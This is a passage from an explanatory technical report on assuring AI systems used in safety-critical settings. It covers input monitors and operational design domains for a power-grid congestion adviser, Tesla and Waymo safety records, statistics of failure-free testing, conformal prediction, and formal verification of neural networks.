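D² is 4.2 if both readings are two standard deviations above average, but 80 if one is two above and the other two below. When the training data follow a normal distribution, D² exceeds 9.2 only 1 per cent of the time, so a monitor with that threshold would accept the first pair and reject the second. The formula works less well if the training data form separate clusters, such as one for summer and one for winter, because the average may lie in the empty space between them.

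A monitor can also compare predictions from several models trained on different samples of the data. If five models predict that a switching action will leave a line at 78 to 81 per cent of its limit, their agreement is mild evidence that the grid's state resembles the training data. Predictions ranging from 62 to 103 per cent are a good reason to withhold the advice. Running five models takes about five times the computation of running one, and they can all be wrong if the same kind of event is missing from all their training data.

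According to Cima and colleagues, performance on new data cannot be guaranteed without checking that inputs fit the distribution identified during development. However, a monitor that does this checking can make mistakes.

### Missed exits and false alarms

A monitor with a strict threshold misses few exits from the operational design domain (ODD) but raises many false alarms. Suppose 100 of the adviser's 3,650 recommendations a year come from states outside its ODD that a range check would miss.

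| Threshold | Exits caught | Exits missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (10 per cent false-alarm rate) | 95 | 5 | 355 | 21 per cent |
| Loose (1 per cent false-alarm rate) | 70 | 30 | 36 | 66 per cent |

If each false alarm means ten minutes of work without the adviser, the strict threshold adds about 53 hours of such work a year and catches 25 more exits. A grid company would probably accept that trade-off. But operators may start ignoring an alarm that is wrong four times out of five, so the monitor should withhold the advice instead of displaying a warning beside it.

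Published results for monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on the test. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2018) describes a method that reduced the share of unfamiliar images an image classifier's monitor accepted from 34.7 to 4.3 per cent, with the monitor set to wrongly reject 5 per cent of familiar images. But the unfamiliar images came from a different collection, and data from a power grid just outside the system's intended conditions may look much more like the training data.

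In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues question the principle behind many of these monitors. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty and internal features are unreliable signs of unfamiliar input. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane if the picture contains the features that separate the two animals, and may be uncertain about an ordinary picture of an unusual dog. They show that some of these errors are irreducible, so adjusting the threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for another. Similarly, five versions of the adviser could disagree on an ordinary day because two switching actions were almost equally good.

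A buyer needs the monitor's error rates for departures from the stated conditions that could happen on its own grid. The supplier can simulate states just beyond each limit, such as a load of 21 GW or wind and solar at 65 per cent, and count how many the monitor catches. Running the monitor on a year of normal records would give the false alarm rate.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla stated the conditions under which Autopilot was meant to work but did not enforce them. Autopilot was a Level 2 feature, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla's manual restricted the steering function to limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

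In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to limit the use of systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash at Delray Beach, Florida, again on a road with crossing traffic.

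The other five companies replied to the recommendation. Tesla had not formally replied by October 2021, when the NTSB's chair wrote to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. But it had told investigators that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 features, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

Tesla's position has some support in J3016. Under the standard, a Level 3 system should let a driver switch it on only inside its ODD, whereas at Level 2 the driver decides when to use the feature. But leaving the decision to drivers doesn't mean they make it well, and the two Florida crashes are evidence that some do not. Enforcing the ODD was also feasible, since road type is one of the easiest conditions for a car to check, and from 2017 General Motors used maps to restrict its Super Cruise feature to suitable highways.

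Enforcing the domain would not have prevented every death. In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a barrier on a freeway in Mountain View, California. The NTSB found that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. Tesla intended Autopilot for freeways, so a limit on road types would not have prevented the crash.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened its own investigation in 2021. Tesla disagreed with its analysis but recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 for a software update. The update added warnings and checks on the driver but did not confine the feature to suitable highways. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened another into whether the update was adequate.

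By 2026 much of the scrutiny had moved to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Level 2 product that Tesla also offers for city streets, so the type of road matters less as a boundary and visibility matters more. NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which the software did not quickly alert drivers in fog and other poor conditions, according to AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). In March the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla has told NHTSA that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

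These crashes appear to be missed exits. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone to detect hazards, so fog can blind the driving software and make it harder for the car to detect that failure. A monitor with a different kind of sensor would be less likely to fail at the same moment. Nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a rate of missed exits, which also depends on how often the software alerted drivers in time. Outsiders cannot easily find that out. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case are either fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction.

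### Hidden conditions, changing grids and emergencies

Some conditions are impossible to monitor because nobody measures them or thinks to list them. EASA uses the term "novelty" for a case that is inside every listed limit but would have been outside if the developers had listed one more condition. Examples include the pets' prescriptions that caused errors in NarxCare and the overgrown trees that shut down FirstEnergy's lines in 2003. An adviser working within all five of its limits would have treated those lines' spare capacity as available.

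A supplier can sometimes replace a hidden condition with one that people can check. The date of the last tree inspection could stand in for the height of the trees, just as a storm warning stands in for damage that has not happened yet. Such substitutes are imperfect, and they help only with hidden conditions that somebody has already thought of. This objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat an ODD as proof of safety, but it does not justify doing without one.

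The world also changes after the supplier writes the ODD. None of the adviser's five conditions covers the network itself. If developers built several large solar farms in the south, the share of wind and solar could stay below 60 per cent while power began to flow north along lines that used to carry it south. EASA recommends looking for such drift by comparing recorded operating data with the training data. That takes time, because a month of unusual flows may be due only to unusual weather.

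Grid companies usually know about new lines and power stations long before they enter service, so they need not wait to detect them from statistics. The ODD could name the version of the network on which the supplier tested the adviser. After any major change, the adviser would then stay out of use until the supplier had repeated the tests. On a grid that changes every month, this would be practical only if most of the testing were automatic.

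The hardest objection to answer is that a narrow ODD excludes the emergencies in which operators most want help. The adviser would switch itself off when a storm approached or a second line failed, leaving operators to manage alone, perhaps out of practice after months of relying on its good advice. EASA's operational domain covers foreseeable emergencies at the level of the whole system, so the supplier and the grid company have to plan for them even when the AI component's ODD excludes them.

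Widening the ODD without evidence would be worse, since operators would receive untested advice when they had the least time to question it. But suppliers can produce some of the evidence. If simulating the loss of two lines takes one second, testing all 79,800 pairs in each of the 16 combinations of load and wind would take about 355 hours on one processor, or less than 18 hours on 20. If the adviser performed well in these tests, the supplier could reasonably include the loss of a second line in the ODD. Severe storms are much harder to include because they can damage many lines and meters at once, in patterns that no simulation fully covers.

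Before buying the adviser, a grid company should check what share of the year and what share of past overloads fall inside the ODD. An adviser might be inside its ODD for 95 per cent of the year, but if 12 of last year's 20 serious overloads happened in the other 5 per cent, it could have helped with only eight of them.

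## Stating how well a system performs

The congestion adviser's ODD defines where the tool should work. The operator also needs a statement of how well the tool is expected to perform there, giving a measured or proven level of performance, the metric, the uncertainty and the conditions under which that level holds. Some laws require suppliers to declare a system's accuracy, but a percentage alone omits most of the information a buyer needs.

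### What a complete claim contains

A supplier who says the adviser is "99 per cent accurate" has not said what counts as accurate or how the figure was measured. A complete performance claim has six parts.

| Part | Claim for the congestion adviser |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of recommendations that relieve the overload and keep the grid within the N-1 rule |
| Conditions | Inside the ODD, on the network as it stood last year |
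| Sample | All 3,650 recommendations made last year, none of them used in training |
| Result and uncertainty | 99.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 98.8 to 99.4 |
| Worst subgroup | 60 per cent of the 50 recommendations made with a major line out, interval 46 to 72 |
| Version | Model 3.1, with the software and data feeds used in the test |

The interval comes from a method that captures the true rate 95 per cent of the time. It is much wider for the maintenance days because there were only 50 recommendations on those days, although they included 20 of the year's 30 errors.

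The supplier should name the subgroups before looking at the results. Otherwise it can divide the year in whichever way makes the worst group look best, for example by merging maintenance days with the quiet weekends around them.

### Errors that differ in cost

Accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose one adviser makes 30 errors a year that waste £5,000 each, and a rival makes ten, two of which black out a town at a cost of £20 million each. The rival is more accurate (99.7 per cent compared with 99.2), yet its errors cost just over £40 million, while the first adviser's cost £150,000. The supplier should therefore report unsafe recommendations separately from inefficient ones.

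Forecasts have the same problem when being wrong in one direction costs more. If each megawatt of missing reserve power costs a grid company £900 and each unused megawatt costs £100, the company should buy enough to cover demand nine times out of ten, because 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.9. A forecast of average demand would leave it short about half the time. Forecasters score such a target with the pinball loss. For a forecast q of the level that demand y should stay below with probability τ, the loss is

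τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is not.

With τ = 0.9, a forecast that is 10 MW too low scores 9 and one that is 10 MW too high scores 1, which matches the ratio of the costs.

### What failure-free tests can show

If an unsafe recommendation could cause a blackout, the supplier will hope to find none in testing. Even then, the true rate may not be zero. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is unsafe. The chance that n independent test scenarios all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

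(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If p were any higher, a clean test would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening.

| Scenarios without a failure | Upper limit per recommendation | Unsafe recommendations a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 36 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 3.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 0.36 |
| 109,000 | 0.0027 per cent | 0.1 |

The result from three thousand scenarios is compatible with an unsafe recommendation every few months. To support a claim of no more than one unsafe recommendation in ten years, the supplier needs about 109,000 scenarios without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 173,000. If the developers fix the fault and release a new version, they have to restart the count.

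The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent and resemble the cases in which the adviser will be used. Three thousand snapshots of the grid taken five minutes apart cover only ten days, perhaps all in one spell of mild weather, and contain far less information than 3,000 states drawn from several years.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's actual fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

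Testing the adviser against its target is faster in a simulator. At one second each, 109,000 scenarios take about 30 hours, while the same number of recommendations in service would take 30 years. Testers can also run dangerous cases more often than they occur and then reduce their weight in the results. If storms make up 5 per cent of operation but half of the tests, each storm failure counts as a tenth of a failure. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that concentrating on dangerous moments made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. These savings depend on an accurate simulator and an accurate estimate of how often each case occurs.

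### Conservative Bayesian methods

The failure-free calculation leaves out what the engineers knew before the test, such as the results of design reviews or a mathematical proof covering part of the system's behaviour. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify such a distribution in detail, and one chosen for convenience may produce unwarranted confidence.

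Conservative Bayesian methods ask for much less. In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) have the assessor state only a few beliefs, for example a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with that belief and uses the least favourable one. For a target b, higher than ε, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above b. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at or below b is at least

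θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

Suppose b is one unsafe recommendation in ten years and ε is one in a hundred years. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the system's rate is no higher than ε needs about 30,300 scenarios without an unsafe recommendation to become 95 per cent sure that it is no higher than b. An assessor who starts only 50 per cent sure needs about 119,400, more than the 109,000 in the simpler calculation.

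The method therefore doesn't always make approval easier, and its result depends heavily on θ. A supplier benefits from a high value, so an independent assessor should set it and write down the reasons. A critic who disagrees with the 90 per cent can put in another number and see how many more tests are needed, which an ordinary claim of "engineering judgement" doesn't allow.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

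Test results describe many cases together, but an operator also wants to know how much to rely on today's output. Many models attach a probability to each output. These probabilities are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that about 90 per cent of the recommendations given a 90 per cent chance of success do succeed. Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. An adviser that reported 99.2 per cent every time would be perfectly calibrated over last year but would mislead the operator on every maintenance day.

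Split conformal prediction turns the forecasts of almost any model into ranges with a stated chance of containing the true value. The developer sets aside n cases that the model did not see in training, records the size of each error, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a target of 1 − α, the margin is the error in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a 90 per cent target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 14 MW and the model predicts that a line will carry 380 MW, the operator sees a range of 366 to 394 MW.

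This works because, if the new case comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds regardless of how the model works or how its errors are distributed.

The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over future cases. A particular developer's coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration errors, and by about 1 percentage point with 999.

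A more serious limit is that the average can hide a group of cases in which the ranges usually fail. If they contain the true value on 93 per cent of ordinary days but only 33 per cent of stormy days, and 5 per cent of days are stormy, overall coverage is

0.95 × 93 + 0.05 × 33 = 90 per cent.

The supplier's claim would be true, but the operator's range would be wrong on two stormy days out of three. Calibrating stormy days separately helps, but there are only about 18 a year. With 18 errors and a 90 per cent target, k is 18, so the largest storm error of the year sets the margin for every storm. The resulting range may be too wide to be useful, though it would at least show the operator how uncertain the model's forecasts are in storms.

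The assumption that new cases resemble old ones also fails for grid data, because demand, weather and prices change with the season. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method that widens the predicted ranges after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. This keeps the long-run share of outcomes that fall within the ranges near the target, but the method adjusts for a change only after misses occur.

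O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025) tested conformal methods adapted to time series in *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting in the Day-Ahead and Real-Time Balancing Market*. The methods gave more reliable coverage than traditional models, and combining them with quantile regression, which predicts the ends of the range directly, kept the ranges narrow. They also simulated a battery that traded on the forecasts, and it earned more with the combined method. This is a useful test because trading is what the forecasts are for. But a trader can recover from a bad week, so higher average earnings are weak evidence that grid operators could rely on the same ranges during a storm.

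### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes unusually detailed figures for its driverless taxis. It reports that by June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Three crashes involved a serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

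The distance is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the US regulator NHTSA. Its human benchmark uses police records and mileage from the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. An estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 per cent. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury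 claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, used another method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes, which made the comparison less favourable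 to Waymo.

Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that 50 million miles cannot be compared with the 222 billion that people drove. This objection is weak because the precision of such a comparison depends mostly on the smaller sample, and the interval already reflects that there were only 64 crashes.

The results for separate cities and road users deserve more caution. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the cars did about as well as human drivers, but that result is based on only two crashes. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could be much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo, with over five times the mileage, counts nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65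 it would expect from human drivers.

The choice of human benchmark can affect a safety comparison as much as the car's record does. For San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Much of the gap is probably because IIHS averaged a whole urban area, whereas Waymo weighted its figure towards busy districts and added unreported crashes. Both comparisons favour the cars, by 76 and 90 per cent respectively, but a supplier that could choose its own benchmark could make a mediocre system look good.

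Driverless cars also have an advantage unrelated to driving, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the severity of crashes across all companies' driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless cars' crashes, in 44 per cent of those with an occupied car, and in 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82 per cent. This is a good reply because it suggests that the cars avoid violent collisions, not only injuries to their own passengers.

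Jang found another problem with the crash reports, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had hit the other party. A language model that read the companies' descriptions classified only seven of these crashes that way. Human readers may do better, but Teoh and colleagues also relied on these descriptions, many of which were partly redacted.

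The sharpest dispute is over which drivers to compare driverless taxis with. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argues that driverless taxis would replace professional drivers, so regulators should compare them with New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. By that comparison, Waymo has 67 per cent fewer injury crashes but 1.5 times the rate of crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* replies that Waymo's rate of these serious crashes is based on only three in 220 million miles, compared with 16 in 1.75 billion for New York's fleet, and that the margins of error overlap. Changing Lanes notes that in one of the three, a human driver going 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars and pushed one of them into a Waymo. Leaving out that crash would make the two rates almost identical, but a fair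 analysis would also have to leave out similar crashes involving the human-driven fleet.

Open Plans makes a reasonable point about professional drivers, particularly for a city deciding whether to license the service. Its finding about severe crashes is much weaker, and it concedes that the mileage is too limited for a firm conclusion.

A crash rate can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that might pass stopped school buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed a software fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

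Later that month Waymo recalled its cars because they might enter closed freeway lanes or misjudge an officer's directions at a junction. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California had already barred the cars from its freeways after several entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. The 82 per cent figure covers only surface streets, so none of this contradicts it, but a passenger on a freeway could easily have assumed it applied there too.

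### Grid-control competitions

Grid-control agents have no service record comparable to Waymo's, so most of the evidence about them comes from simulation. Since 2019, the French transmission operator RTE has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. An agent controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It can reconnect lines, rearrange substations and change generator output, and it has to avoid a blackout while keeping costs low. The organisers score it on scenarios the entrants have not seen. In one track of the 2020 competition, a simulated opponent disconnected lines.

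The winner of both tracks that year, described in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), used a learned policy to propose a short list of actions and a planner to simulate each one before choosing. The 2022 winner also searched ahead. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agent reduced the average need for redispatch (paying power stations to change their output) by 60 per cent in simulation.

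These results show that software can find switching actions that relieve congestion. They are weaker evidence for learning itself, because in a later comparison by Lehna and colleagues, a rule-based agent with N-1 checks performed about as well as a learned one. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a successor built on RTE's simulator, gives researchers standard tasks and adds safety constraints drawn from operators' experience. The researchers tested common learning algorithms on it and concluded that real grids need new methods.

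A competition ranks agents well, but its results support only a modest claim about safety. An agent that survived 24 simulated weeks without a blackout could still fail in up to 12 per cent of weeks, or about six times a year, at the 95 per cent confidence limit. The score also depends on survival and cost, so an agent can score well while repeatedly breaching the N-1 rule.

The simulator leaves out some events that cause real blackouts. It calculates a steady flow of power at each step, so it cannot represent a voltage rise like the one that disconnected Spain and Portugal within 24 seconds. Its agents receive accurate readings of the whole grid, whereas Mussi and colleagues point out that a real-world agent usually sees only part of the state it is acting on. In a control room, a meter may have stopped updating or a breaker's recorded position may be wrong. The agents can also test actions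 on the same grid model that determines their score, so any mistake in that model goes unnoticed. The simulator also has no human operator who might misunderstand or reject an agent's advice.

A grid company could fill part of this gap by running the adviser silently alongside its operators for a year. Engineers would compare the loads it predicted with the loads the meters recorded, including on days with faulty data. This would test its predictions for the actions operators took, but not for the recommendations nobody carried out.

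### Versions, updates and drift

A performance figure applies only to a complete configuration, including the model, the software around it, the hardware, the sensors and the settings. Driverless cars have no common crash rate, even among systems that aim for the same level of automation. Autoware and Waymo's software, for example, both aim for Level 4, where the car drives itself under stated conditions. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It passed 6 of 14 tests of driving competence and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver.

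The same model can behave differently on another computer. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when a system moves from the development environment to the equipment used in operation. Engineers often round a model's numbers to make it run faster. If rounding lowers a predicted overload risk from 0.501 to 0.499, an adviser that acts only above 0.500 will no longer make its recommendation. The supplier should therefore repeat its tests on the hardware that the control room will use.

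Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases. It argues that separating them would make the results too uncertain, and says it assesses each release before deployment. The arithmetic supports the first point. If a release had driven 10 million miles without a serious crash, the upper limit on its serious-crash rate would be 0.30 per million miles. That is above the human rate of 0.21, so the release's record alone could not show that it was safer than people. The combined figure is good evidence about Waymo's development over several years, but weaker evidence about the latest release.

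Simulated tests are easier to repeat. The congestion adviser's supplier could run all 109,000 scenarios again after every update. But if developers keep correcting the adviser until it passes them, the scenarios gradually become training data, so the supplier needs a fresh set that the developers have not seen.

Performance can also drift without an update, and a simple way to detect this is to count errors each month. At last year's rate the adviser makes 2.5 errors a month, and a month with seven or more would occur by chance only about once in six years. If the rate doubled to five a month, the count would have only a 24 per cent chance of reaching seven in any given month, so detecting the change would take about four months on average. Charts that add up small excesses from month to month usually detect a lasting change sooner.

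Engineers cannot rely on counting failures that should happen once in ten years, because the damage would be done before there were enough to count. They have to watch something more frequent that tends to get worse first, such as how often measured line loads fall outside their predicted conformal ranges. With about 300 recommendations a month and a 90 per cent target, roughly 30 loads should fall outside. If 60 do, the grid has probably changed in some way that the adviser has not learned, even if every recommendation so far has been safe.

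The supplier and the grid company should agree in advance which events require a new statement. For the adviser, these could be a new model or data feed, a major change to the network, a wider ODD, or a monitor that stays above its limit for two months. Until the supplier repeats the tests, the old figures describe a system that is no longer in use. The supplier should keep earlier statements available with the new one, so that a buyer can tell whether the system improved or only the measurement method changed. Waymo (2025) does this in the release notes for its crash data, which describe each change in data or method and link to the earlier versions.

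## Proving limits on behaviour and adding safeguards

The congestion adviser could pass 109,000 test scenarios and still recommend a dangerous action in the next one. Engineers can sometimes prove that a model's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. They can also add a safeguard, a separate, simpler component that checks, blocks or replaces the model's output.

### How a proof works

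Formal verification starts with a set of inputs and a property that the output should have for all of them. A program called a verifier looks for a proof that the property always holds, or for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks it. The verifier may run out of time and return neither. A verifier is sound if everything it claims to prove is true.

Many of the networks that engineers verify consist of units called ReLUs. Each unit adds up its inputs with different weights, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. With one input x between 0 and 1, two such units could compute

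y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 1.5. A thousand tests would leave infinitely many values of x untried. Interval arithmetic covers them all by tracking only the lowest and highest values each part can take. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 1, as does the second. Their sum lies between 0 and 2, which does not prove this.

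The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as unrelated, even though the first reaches 1 only when x is 1 and the second only when x is 0. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem.

| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

In both halves y is at most 1, so the property holds. The true maximum is also 1, because y equals 1 when x is 0. If the property had been that y stays below 0.9, x = 0 would have been a counterexample.

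Splitting soon becomes expensive. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Modern verifiers try to find tighter bounds before they split. A method called CROWN uses straight lines instead of intervals. Between z = −1 and z = 1, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. For the first unit that line equals x, and for the second it equals 1 − x, so

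y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1

and the proof needs no split at all. Larger networks rarely work out so neatly, and verifiers usually have to combine such lines with splitting.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. They tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. It then scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

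Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, adapted the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Their verifier lets units temporarily give impossible values while it searches, corrects them one by one, and splits only when repeated corrections fail. It checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
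| In the same kind of situation, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network tested | |
| With a large vertical separation after a "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

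The last counterexample confirmed an error that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

ACAS Xu is now one of the smaller problems in an annual competition for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, with networks ranging from a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. The larger figure can mislead, because some of the classifier's problems test only whether changing a single pixel could change the answer. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The penalty is reasonable, since a regulator could approve a dangerous system because of a false proof.

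Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) write in *E-Globe* that current verification methods still trade off the size of the neural network they can handle against the ability to settle every question. They tested their own faster verifier on two standard collections of small images.

### Worst cases on power grids

Grid companies repeatedly solve a problem called optimal power flow, in which they choose each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping lines and generators within their limits. A trained neural network can approximate the solution much faster than a conventional program, but its answer may break some of the limits.

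In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated how badly neural networks could violate a grid's operating limits. Each network had three layers of 50 ReLUs, and the simulated grids had between 9 and 300 nodes. The researchers let each load vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. They represented each ReLU with a yes-or-no variable and a few linear inequalities, so that a standard optimiser could search the whole range of loads for the largest violation. On a laptop, this took an average of 3.4 minutes to prepare and 1.4 minutes to solve.

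On the 118-node grid, the largest line overload in 100,000 sampled cases was 15.6 MW, while the proven worst case was 510.8 MW, almost 33 times as large. Both figures are averages over five trained networks. Random tests can show that dangerous inputs are rare, but they are a poor way to find the worst one. On the 57-node grid, the same method proved that no permitted combination of loads could make the trained network overload a line.

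The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of loads, where a model has the fewest nearby training examples. On three of the grids, narrowing the range to 68–92 per cent cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. A supplier can therefore improve its guarantees by training the model on a wider range than the ODD allows.

These proofs rely on a simplified linear model of the grid that leaves out changes in voltage. The full equations are much harder. According to *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022), researchers working on a 39-node grid had failed to find the worst line overload within five hours.

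Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used CROWN to prove limits on constraint violations under the full AC power flow equations for grids of 57 to 793 nodes. They also penalised the worst-case violations during training. The largest network had three layers of 250 ReLUs. The verifier searched for up to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and up to 300 seconds on the two larger ones.

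The networks did not necessarily obey all the operational constraints, although Giraud and colleagues describe their work as verifying them all. On the 793-node grid, the new training reduced the proven limit on voltage violations from 53 times the normal voltage to 0.35 times. On a 400-kilovolt line, a violation of 0.35 would be 140 kilovolts beyond the permitted range. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05, so the true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35. The result was much better on the 57-node grid, where the researchers proved that no line would exceed its limit.

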